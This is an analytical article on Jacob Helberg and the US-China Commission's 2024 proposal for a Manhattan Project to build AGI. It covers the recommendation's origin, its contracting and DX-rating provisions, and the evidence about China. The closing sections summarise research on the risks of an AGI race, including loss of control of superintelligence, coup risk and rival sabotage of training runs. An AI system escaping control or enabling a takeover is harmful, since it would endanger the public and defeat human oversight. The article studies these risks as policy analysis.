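# Jacob Helberg and the Proposal for a Manhattan Project to Build AGI, 2024 to 2025

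## Helberg, the Commission and the origin of the recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission), which advises the US Congress on China, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive work. The Manhattan Project was the American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Commission listed the proposal first among its ten key recommendations for the year.

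Jacob Helberg, one of the twelve commissioners, defended the AGI recommendation to Reuters on the day it came out. He was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the US military and intelligence agencies. His part in the proposal matters more now that he has become an Under Secretary of State, but saying he "championed" it would overstate his role.

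### What the Commission is

Congress created the Commission on October 30, 2000, around the time of the debates over China's entry into the World Trade Organization. It must monitor how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security, and report on this every year. The Democratic and Republican leaders of the House and the Senate each choose three members for two-year terms. The Commission cannot make policy, pass laws, fund programs or give orders to agencies, and Congress is free to ignore its advice.

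The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission prepared its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by holding six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses, taking classified and unclassified briefings, and traveling to Taiwan and Japan. The hearings covered emerging technologies, consumer products, China's plans for countering US military intervention, the Middle East, trade strategy and stockpiling, but none had AGI as its announced subject. The text was current as of October 11, 2024, more than three weeks before the presidential election, so the AGI recommendation is unlikely to have been a response to Donald Trump's victory.

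At the report's release on November 19, Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, counted 32 recommendations, of which the commissioners had voted to mark ten as particularly important. All twelve members voted to approve the report as a whole. Every member, including Helberg, is therefore answerable for the AGI recommendation, but we cannot tell from the vote who wanted it most.

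### Helberg's career and the TikTok campaign

Helberg came to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission from the technology industry. According to the Commission's official biography, *Jacob Helberg*, he led Google's internal product policy work against foreign interference from 2016 to 2020. Before that he was on the founding team of GeoQuant, which forecasts political risk. In 2021 he published *The Wires of War*, a book about an escalating technological conflict between Western democracies and authoritarian states such as China and Russia.

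The book helped Helberg gain access in Washington. He said that Kevin McCarthy, the leader of the House Republicans, displayed it on his wall and shared it with colleagues, according to *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, a May 2024 Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald. McCarthy later appointed Helberg to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The Commission dates the appointment to 2022, while other accounts put it in 2023, the year McCarthy became Speaker. Helberg's term ran to the end of 2024.

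In 2022 Helberg also arranged a dinner in Washington for about 100 venture capitalists and lawmakers. More dinners followed, and the group became the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors and defense companies together with members of Congress. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and several other senators from both parties attended its first public event on May 1, 2024, which closed with a video message from Trump.

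By then Helberg had made his name by winning a campaign against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. For more than a year he accepted every speaking engagement and television appearance, invited lawmakers to his home in Miami and flew to Washington three times a week. He said he had spoken to over 100 members of Congress. He and the investor Vinod Khosla signed a full-page newspaper advertisement that called the app a "weapon of war". In April 2024 President Biden signed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned. The Post's reporters described Helberg's warnings about TikTok as "largely undocumented", but nobody disputes the effort he put into the campaign, which is a useful comparison for what he later did about AGI.

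### The Palantir post and the charge of a conflict of interest

In August 2023, while serving on the Commission, Helberg became an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. Critics soon pointed out that the company stood to gain from the rivalry on which Helberg was advising Congress. In *There's a 'tech war' brewing between the U.S. and China*, published in Fortune that September, Daniel (2023) noted that government customers accounted for $302 million of Palantir's $533 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2023, and that a "tech war" would probably help the company.

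The fullest version of the charge appeared in The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024). Bill Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US military spending, called the double role "a clear conflict-of-interest". Scott Amey, general counsel at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the narrower point that Helberg should make clear, whenever he recommended a policy, whether he was speaking as Palantir's adviser or as Congress's. Helberg's biography on the Commission's website led with the Palantir job, but no one mentioned the company at a hearing he co-chaired in February 2024. The experts The Intercept consulted saw no legal bar to his holding both posts. Neither the Commission nor Palantir answered the reporter's questions.

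Helberg answered the broader accusation that his circle of investors and executives was serving itself. In the Post article that the Daily Herald reprinted, he called such criticism "unhealthy." He said companies profited from making weapons in the Second World War, then asked, "But then didn't the whole country benefit even more?" This may be a good defense of the policy, but it doesn't address Amey's point about disclosure, which would hold even if the policy were right.

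The charge applies less directly to the AGI recommendation. Palantir builds software on top of AI models and was not racing to develop AGI, so it would have gained from a federal program, but only indirectly. Investments in the AI developers are more relevant. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, draws on the financial disclosure that Helberg filed in 2025. He reported Palantir stock worth between $100,001 and $250,000, which he promised to sell. He kept interests in two venture capital firms, Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures, whose holdings include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. His husband, the investor Keith Rabois, has worked at both firms. Large federal contracts for leading AI companies could plausibly have raised the value of such interests. None of this shows that Helberg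 voted for financial reasons, and eleven other commissioners voted the same way.

### What Helberg said about AI before November 2024

Helberg had been describing AI as a contest with China for at least a year before the report. In September 2023 he told CNBC that the two countries were "in a race for global leadership in artificial intelligence", and that China saw AI as a way to leapfrog American military power. The examples Daniel relayed from him were ordinary military uses: drones, computer vision and autonomous underwater vehicles.

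Helberg gave a fuller argument on February 1, 2024, when he and Commissioner Michael Wessel co-chaired the first hearing of the 2024 cycle. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published the hearing as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). In his opening statement, Helberg described AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could find a weakness in software, locate tanks in a satellite image or anticipate an adversary's next move. He thought the greatest risk to America was underestimating how much such intelligence would change military power over the following decade.

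The economic half of Helberg's statement began with population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if its workers became as productive as American ones, its economy would be about four times as large, and perhaps its military too. "So parity means the West is losing," Helberg concluded, and he asked for "technology dominance" as the goal of American policy. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument is weak where it assumes that a lead in advanced technology is what keeps Chinese productivity down, since schooling, capital and institutions also separate the two economies. Still, anyone who accepts the argument can easily support a program to get ahead and stay ahead in AI.

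Helberg's opening statement at the hearing did not mention AGI or propose a government program to build AI. Its one concrete demand concerned TikTok. On the hearing's AI panel, witnesses from the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security, two research organizations that work on defense, discussed China's military use of AI and quantum technology.

After the TikTok law passed, Helberg made AI the focus of his work. In a podcast interview published on the day of the May forum (Chartable, 2024), he urged Congress to prepare for a future conflict with China in which AI would be decisive. The Post, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that he and his associates were drafting an executive order for a second Trump presidency. The order would have dismantled the Biden administration's AI rules, and the group planned to press the government to fund AI grants and contracts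 instead. Helberg declined to comment on the order, but he told Forbes (2024) that existing laws already governed AI well enough and that "a morass of red tape" would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

An unnamed Silicon Valley figure who moved in the same circles as Helberg told Forbes that until recently Helberg "didn't have a view on AI". This is a single anonymous remark, and the 2023 CNBC interview counts against it. Helberg wanted American dominance in AI, public money for it and few rules, all of which fit the later recommendation, but his earlier statements did not mention AGI specifically.

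### Aschenbrenner and other precedents

The best-known case for a government AGI project came from outside the Commission, in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and could then take over AI research, compressing years of progress into perhaps one. This would produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. He thought whoever had it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

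Aschenbrenner also argued that the AI companies could not protect their secrets from Chinese espionage, and that no startup should be in charge of a technology with such military importance. He therefore expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The companies would still do much of the work, perhaps as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon. He was predicting such a project as well as advocating it, because he believed the government would step in once officials understood what was coming.

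Aschenbrenner's essays could have influenced the commissioners, as they appeared four months before the Commission closed its text, but there is no direct evidence that they did. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later report on how such a project might work, mentions both Aschenbrenner and the Commission in its account of how the idea spread, but does not trace the recommendation to the essays. It also reports that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years. Neither Helberg nor his fellow commissioner Michael Kuiken credited Aschenbrenner in their published remarks on the recommendation to Reuters, Axios and The Washington Times. The two proposals also differ in emphasis. Aschenbrenner's main worry was keeping the technology secure and under a proper chain of command, while the specific measures in the AGI recommendation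 concern contracts, funding and priority for supplies.

In July 2024 The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) described a draft executive order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. Staff of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank run by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The article does not name Helberg, and it is unclear whether this was the draft that his group was reportedly preparing in May. Both drafts opposed Biden's rules, but the projects described in July were for military technology rather than AGI.

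### Who proposed it

The most direct evidence suggests that Michael Kuiken proposed the idea. In a February 2025 interview with Axios, he recalled telling the other commissioners "when I put this idea on the table" that they should assume China's progress might surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. Asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, he granted that there were "definitely risks along the way", but said he would rather the US government have the capability than the Chinese government.

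This is Kuiken's own account, given afterwards in an interview that Axios condensed, but other facts support it. Kuiken also argued for the recommendation in public when the report came out. The Washington Times (2024) quoted him as saying that "being the first mover on artificial general intelligence is critical" and that the United States would otherwise be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage". His background is also consistent with his account. He had spent two decades as a congressional aide, according to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, and had been Schumer's senior national security adviser. The proposal to race China to AGI therefore seems to have come from a former aide to the Senate's leading Democrat rather than from Helberg, the Trump donor who worked at Palantir.

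The record of the February 2024 hearing, at which Helberg called for technological dominance, does not list Kuiken as a commissioner, but the November report does. If Kuiken brought the idea to his colleagues as a commissioner, he did so between the hearing and the report.

Helberg's documented role came at the end, on November 19, 2024, when Tong quoted him for Reuters. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* identified him as both a commissioner and an adviser to Palantir's chief executive. Helberg said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He added, "China is racing towards AGI ... It's critical that we take them extremely seriously." Whether China was racing towards AGI is a separate question. He also described energy as a bottleneck for training large AI models and suggested that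 faster permits for data centers might be one way for government and industry to work together.

These remarks support the claim that Helberg voted for the AGI recommendation and defended it in the press. He "championed" it only in that loose sense. The word is wrong if it means that he thought of the proposal or led the effort to get it adopted, and nothing he is known to have done for it resembles the flights, advertisements and meetings of his TikTok campaign. Even the Revolving Door Project's profile of Helberg, which is meant to catalog his influence on AI policy, omits the recommendation. On present evidence, Kuiken was the commissioner who championed the idea, though posts or interviews from those weeks could still show Helberg pushing harder for it than the Reuters quotations do.

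## What the recommendation asked for and the evidence behind it

All twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved the recommendation. Its short text states a goal, defines AGI in one sentence and sets out two actions for Congress, but leaves nearly everything else open.

The Commission recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The rival in this race was China. "Acquiring" is a term from government procurement, and it is unclear whether the government would have owned an AGI system, bought access to a company's system, or only made sure that an American company got there first. The Commission also wrote of "U.S. AGI leadership", which fits the last of these best.

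### The definition of AGI

The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards, since a system that matched a competent person in every field would meet only the first. The second is closer to what people in the field usually call superintelligence. The Washington Times and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, both quoted the sentence with "usurp" instead of "surpass", so at least one released version apparently had the wrong word.

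AI companies have used lower or more gradual standards. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". A 2023 Google DeepMind paper describes five levels rather than a single threshold. A system at the lowest level, "Emerging", matches unskilled people, and one at the highest, "Superhuman", outperforms every skilled person. The second half of the Commission's definition corresponds to the highest level, while a lower level would satisfy the first half.

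This matters because a contract has to specify what the contractor will deliver. Under the Commission's wording, two officials could look at the same system and disagree about whether the program had succeeded. The original Manhattan Project did not have this problem, since it was easy to tell whether a bomb had exploded. The Commission has nevertheless kept the definition, which *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a research paper by one of its analysts, repeats unchanged.

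### Contracts, money and the wartime comparison

The first action was for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Congress normally provides money one year at a time, which makes it hard for an agency to promise purchases far ahead. A multiyear commitment would make it easier for a company to justify building a data center or ordering chips before it had other customers.

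The Commission did not say how much this would cost. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that it gave no specific investment strategies. Six months later, Kuiken estimated at an event that the program would need $10 billion to $30 billion over a period of years (The Washington Times, 2025). His fellow commissioner Randall Schriver said at the same event that the government would also have to change how it buys technology.

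These sums are small by the industry's standards. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI capital investment in 2025 alone. Even the top of Kuiken's range, spread over several years, is less than a tenth of that. Federal money on this scale probably would not have determined who built AGI first, although guaranteed orders and priority for supplies might still have helped.

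Kuiken defended the historical comparison in his February 2025 interview with Axios, pointing out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had both relied on contracts with industry. He said the AGI project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

This is true, but it leaves out much of how the wartime project worked. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, but the Army directed the whole effort under one general, Leslie Groves, and the government owned the plants and what they made. Atomic bombs also had no commercial market. By 2024, private companies owned the leading AI models and were selling them to the public, so a federal contract would have made the government one more customer, though a large one. The Commission borrowed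 the Manhattan Project's urgency and use of contractors, but not its chain of command. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) objected to the comparison for a different reason, that the wartime project was too narrow a model.

### What the Commission left out

The recommendation names no lead agency and sets no deadline. It also contains no plan for protecting the technology from theft and no provision for AI safety. The Commission was much more specific elsewhere. In its fourth key recommendation, on export controls, it asked for a joint task force with its own budget and staff, listed five departments that should take part, and put the national security advisor in charge. In its tenth, it gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to complete an assessment. The commissioners were asking Congress to fund an AGI program as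 well as study it, though they may have thought the program was too new for such details.

The lack of a security plan is the hardest omission to reconcile with the Commission's own reasoning. If China wants AGI badly enough to race for it, it will also try to steal it. Gladstone AI, a company that had spent months studying how a national AI project might work, concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI lab, the Washington Times reported. If so, a program that sped up the labs without securing them could have sped up China's work too.

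The Commission's recommendation did not call for requiring companies to show that they could control an AGI system before receiving federal money to build one. Congress or an agency could have added that condition later.

### How a DX rating works

The second action was for Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers'.

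The system has two ratings, DO and DX. Under the federal acquisition rule *11.603 Procedures*, DX orders take priority over DO orders, and DO orders take priority over unrated ones. All DO orders rank equally. The Department of Defense (2022) puts DO ratings on the vast majority of its contracts, but only the secretary of defense can approve a DX rating. According to NDIA, a defense industry trade association, very few programs get one.

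The detailed rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), an office of the Commerce Department. A supplier has to rearrange its schedule only if it would otherwise miss the delivery date on a rated order. For example, a supplier with a DO order due in June and a DX order due in July changes nothing if it can finish both on time. If it cannot, the DX order takes priority even though it is due later. When two orders with the same rating conflict, the supplier first fills the one due earlier.

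Ratings also pass down the supply chain. A company with a rated order for a navigation system must use the same rating when it buys semiconductors for that system, and its suppliers must do the same. A DX rating on a data center could therefore apply to orders placed with the companies that make its servers, chips and electrical equipment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supplier has 10,000 AI chips and orders for 14,000, all due on the same day. DX orders account for 5,000, DO orders for 3,000 and unrated commercial orders for 6,000. The supplier must fill the DX and DO orders, which leaves 2,000 chips for the commercial customers, who have to wait for the other 4,000. If the supplier could make 4,000 more chips before the delivery date, everyone would get their chips on time and the ratings would have no effect.

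The rating therefore determines who gets scarce chips but doesn't directly produce more of them. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), the technology chapter of the Commission's report, covers the chip industry. This limit matters for AI because companies such as NVIDIA and AMD design most advanced chips, but a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all of them. A DX order could oblige NVIDIA to serve the AGI program first, but it could not oblige a factory in Taiwan to do so.

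The phrase "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is also very broad. DX ratings are useful because so few programs have them. If every chip, server and transformer bound for an AI data center had one, those orders would rank equally with each other and with orders for the weapons programs that already hold the rating. Suppliers would again have to sort orders by delivery date.

### The commissioners' case for racing

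The commissioners' main argument was that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. In the USCC chapter, they wrote that whichever country led in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, would tip the balance of power in its favor. Kuiken applied this argument to AGI, warning of a "perpetual strategic disadvantage."

The commissioners did not adequately support the word "perpetual." The first Manhattan Project did not give the United States a permanent lead over its rivals. China built an atomic bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the United States, as the commissioners mention in the same chapter. AGI might be different if it sped up AI research, as Aschenbrenner expected, but the Commission did not make that argument in its report.

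Even a lasting lead might be worth less than the commissioners assumed. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance to either country. The country that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might not always succeed.

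Kuiken's second argument was about uncertainty. He had told the other commissioners to expect surprises from China, and in May 2025 he went further. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said, adding that Americans should assume this "at all times". The argument has some merit, since a Chinese lab does not have to publish its best work and underestimating a rival may be a worse mistake than overestimating one.

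Someone who always assumes China is further ahead than it looks will never find evidence to the contrary. The assumption may justify some precaution, but it gives Congress no way to decide how much. Asking the intelligence agencies what they knew about Chinese work on AGI would have been an obvious way to reduce the uncertainty. None of the ten key recommendations did so, although the tenth asked how well the agencies could detect Chinese preparations for war, such as stockpiling oil and food.

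### Was China racing to AGI?

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." This was stronger than anything in Kuiken's argument because it was a claim about what China was doing, not about what the United States should assume.

The Commission's findings did little to support Helberg's case. In the USCC chapter, it found that the United States led in AI models, total computing power and advanced chips. It cited one estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders interviewed in February 2024 thought that Chinese generative AI lagged by at least a year, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the gap at two years or more that April. The Commission also reported that Chinese companies relied heavily on American open models, and that censorship rules could hold back China's own models.

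Some of the evidence did suggest that China was catching up in AI. By June 2024, some analysts thought the best models from Baidu and Zhipu AI matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures. China's share of the top 2 percent of AI researchers had risen from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022. These are good reasons to worry about losing a lead in AI, but a country can try to catch up in AI without trying to build AGI. The Commission's evidence was about AI in general, and a good deal of it concerned China's military uses of AI.

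Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers AI, criticized the report on the day of its release. He found that the Commission mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendations, and offered no evidence that China was racing to build it. He compared the claim of a Chinese race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States.

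Lovely also looked at China's 2017 national AI plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030 and a domestic AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. He thought the 1 trillion yuan target suggested ordinary industrial growth, since AGI would presumably be worth far more.

Lovely also listed several technical errors, which are easy to confirm in the USCC chapter. The Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. It also wrote that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. Lovely took these mistakes, together with the contradictory definition of AGI, as a sign that the authors didn't know enough about the subject.

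One reader replied that Lovely's evidence was thin, because a public plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after almost everyone had changed their minds about AI. The reader also thought the technical errors were irrelevant, because a person can get such details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. But the reader doubted that China was racing yet, and feared that an American program might lead it to start.

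Lovely conceded that the 2017 plan was not the best guide to China's intentions. But he argued that if a commission devoted to studying China could not find evidence of a race to AGI, that was a reason to doubt the race existed.

The reader was right about the 2017 plan. The errors are not much evidence about China, but they suggest that nobody with a working knowledge of AI checked the draft, which is worrying for a report whose first recommendation was about AI. Lovely's last argument is fairly strong, but the Commission received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex, so it may have had evidence that it could not publish. Neither Helberg nor Kuiken suggested this in their published remarks, and Kuiken advised against waiting for the intelligence agencies, so it seems unlikely that he already had proof.

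Claims of this kind had been questioned before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) cites a report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". Altman wanted billions of dollars in government funding. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

### What later evidence shows

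Two months after the report came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Luong describes it as a sign that Chinese labs could approach the best American performance despite export controls on chips. Other Chinese models followed, and by January 2026 Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one broad index of capability at about a quarter of the price.

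R1 supports Kuiken's warning about surprises and makes the two-year gap Tsai described in 2024 look out of date. But it was evidence of what Chinese engineers could do, rather than of a government decision to pursue AGI.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, according to Transformer. In October 2025, NBC News reported that Alibaba had publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence. *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that this challenged the common view that China cares only about practical uses of AI.

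But Chinese companies had much smaller resources than their American competitors. Luong compares the $350 billion or more that the four American companies spent in 2025 with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers, although another estimate put China's total as high as $98 billion. The American company xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. These were each country's largest training runs that year in Luong's comparison.

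The Chinese government has been more cautious than the companies. Its main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, and Transformer found no mention in it of AGI or superintelligence. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is far less than a crash program. Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a large state project to build AGI would probably require.

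The Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" means something closer to "general-purpose AI". Luong explains that Chinese documents use it for broadly capable systems, without measuring them against human intelligence. Americans who read every use of the term as a reference to AGI will therefore overestimate the extent of the race to build it.

By August 2026, CNAS judged that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it was for Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". Kuiken had also used "North Star" to describe the program he wanted the United States to start. Helberg's claim is easier to defend now than in November 2024, but mainly as a description of a few ambitious companies. Luong leaves open whether China prefers its current approach or adopted it because it lacked advanced chips. If the lack of chips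 is the reason, Beijing might pursue AGI more directly once it has enough of them.

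## How AI safety researchers answered the case for a race

People worried about AI risk first discussed the AGI recommendation on two websites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and most of them disliked it. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had spent all day crying about the news and thought an arms race was about the least safe way to approach AGI. Others argued over whether their own community was partly to blame, since it had helped form Aschenbrenner's ideas and many of its policy specialists supported export controls against China.

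On LessWrong, a reader of *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) searched the Commission's report for "alignment" and found no use of the word in the sense of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The recommendations mention safety only in relation to things like consumer products and medical devices imported from China.

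Another commenter expected federal contracts to bring about a "soft nationalization" of the leading labs if officials carried out the plan competently. If they didn't, the commenter thought, they might pick one lab for political reasons, give it a vague contract and fail to supervise it. One commenter, "setting aside AI risk concerns", thought the government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognized that AGI was possible, but doubted Helberg's claim that China was racing. The longer replies that followed were mostly about AI risk.

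### Why a race might defeat itself

A month after the recommendation, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenged the case for a race in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accepted the assumptions behind a race and asked what else followed from them, without trying to settle when superintelligence would arrive or how likely people were to lose control of it.

They identified two such assumptions. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, which they call a decisive military advantage. Its military power would have to grow too quickly for rivals to keep pace, and the new system would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The other assumption is that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about their own survival. A government that did not understand the stakes would have no reason to race.

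Katzke and Futerman wrote about superintelligence rather than AGI because they thought a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, which other countries could do too. The Commission asked for AGI, but half of its definition described something close to superintelligence, and Kuiken's "perpetual strategic disadvantage" only makes sense if the winner's lead is decisive. Their argument therefore applies to the commissioners' case, though not to every program that might be called AGI.

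If both assumptions hold, a race could start a war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman saw only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably reveal it. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

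This last point is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who hoped that a "healthy lead" would give the United States time to get safety right. A lead long enough to spend on safety would also give China the strongest reason to attack. If Chinese spies could steal the research, the lead would disappear, and if they couldn't, China would have more reason to use force.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat any military would also threaten the country that built it. The sudden jump in capability that makes the advantage decisive would leave researchers little time to adapt their control methods, and a race would push them to spend that time increasing capability instead.

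The third danger is to democracy. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. That would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman concluded that a successful American project could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

### Two models of the race

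Supporters of a race often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) used the payoffs in the table below to represent this view, which they opposed in *Against racing to AGI*. Higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
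| US races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Katzke and Futerman argued that the dangers of a race turn it into a trust dilemma, with payoffs like these:

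| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Racing is still the better choice if the rival races, but holding back is now better if the rival holds back. Neither side gains by changing course alone when both race or both hold back, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

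These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much trust the two sides would need. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. The more both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, the less certain each has to be that the other will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman thought that even imperfect inspections could support an agreement.

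Their conclusion depends on the payoff to a country that races alone. A president who was confident that American engineers would keep control of superintelligence, and that China would not dare to attack, might value sole possession of it at more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

Katzke and Futerman also gave an example in which a rational government would race. The government believes its own project has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers just as bad. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent to make waiting the better choice.

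Katzke and Futerman were optimistic that countries could verify such an agreement. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that would be visible to satellites, and auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide further checks. Arms control tends to fail when inspectors cannot distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, or when inspections reveal too many secrets. They thought a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI.

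The argument about verification is the least convincing part of the paper. AI companies also train their commercial models in very large data centers, so an inspector could not easily tell whether the next model would be a better chatbot or something much more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make verification harder.

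### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a policy on the danger of attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They criticized the Commission's proposal as a "Monopoly Strategy", a bid for sole control of superintelligence.

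Hendrycks and colleagues argued that rivals would not wait to see how a country's bid to build AGI first turned out. The leading country could endanger everyone by losing control of its system, or dominate everyone else by keeping control, so its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project early. They might begin by secretly degrading its training runs, then openly attack its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. If every major power knew this, none would dare to try. Hendrycks and colleagues called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

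In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about the paper, Hendrycks (2025) argued that an American Manhattan Project would be especially vulnerable. Rivals could easily find and target its data centers. Many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries, and many others would not get a security clearance. Protecting the project against a superpower would also take enough time and money to slow it down.

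Some of this applies less well to the Commission's proposal. Giving contracts and priority ratings to many companies would not have put AGI development in one place, and a commenter on the post noted that there were already dozens of major data center campuses. But the Commission did propose to announce the goal, and Hendrycks expected rivals to act on signals like an announced race to AGI.

The main weakness of the theory is that sabotage is much less certain to stop an AI project than a nuclear attack is to bring retaliation, and a country cannot know exactly when to act. Nuclear retaliation is certain because the attacker cannot destroy all of its enemy's missiles and submarines. Another commenter suggested that a determined government would put its computers deep underground. The journalist Robert Wright, in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, doubted that governments would read each other's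 intentions well enough. He thought American officials had already failed to see how threatening China found the chip restrictions. He added that if China believed the United States was close to AGI, disabling the chip factories in Taiwan could become a goal in itself.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered other critics. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that once AI systems took over AI research, they might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections ranged from months to years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had warned that a government might attack too early because of poor intelligence. They also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a country loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it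 sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that any race to superintelligence would carry the risk of a mistaken attack, and that a threat could still slow a rival down and push it toward safer methods.

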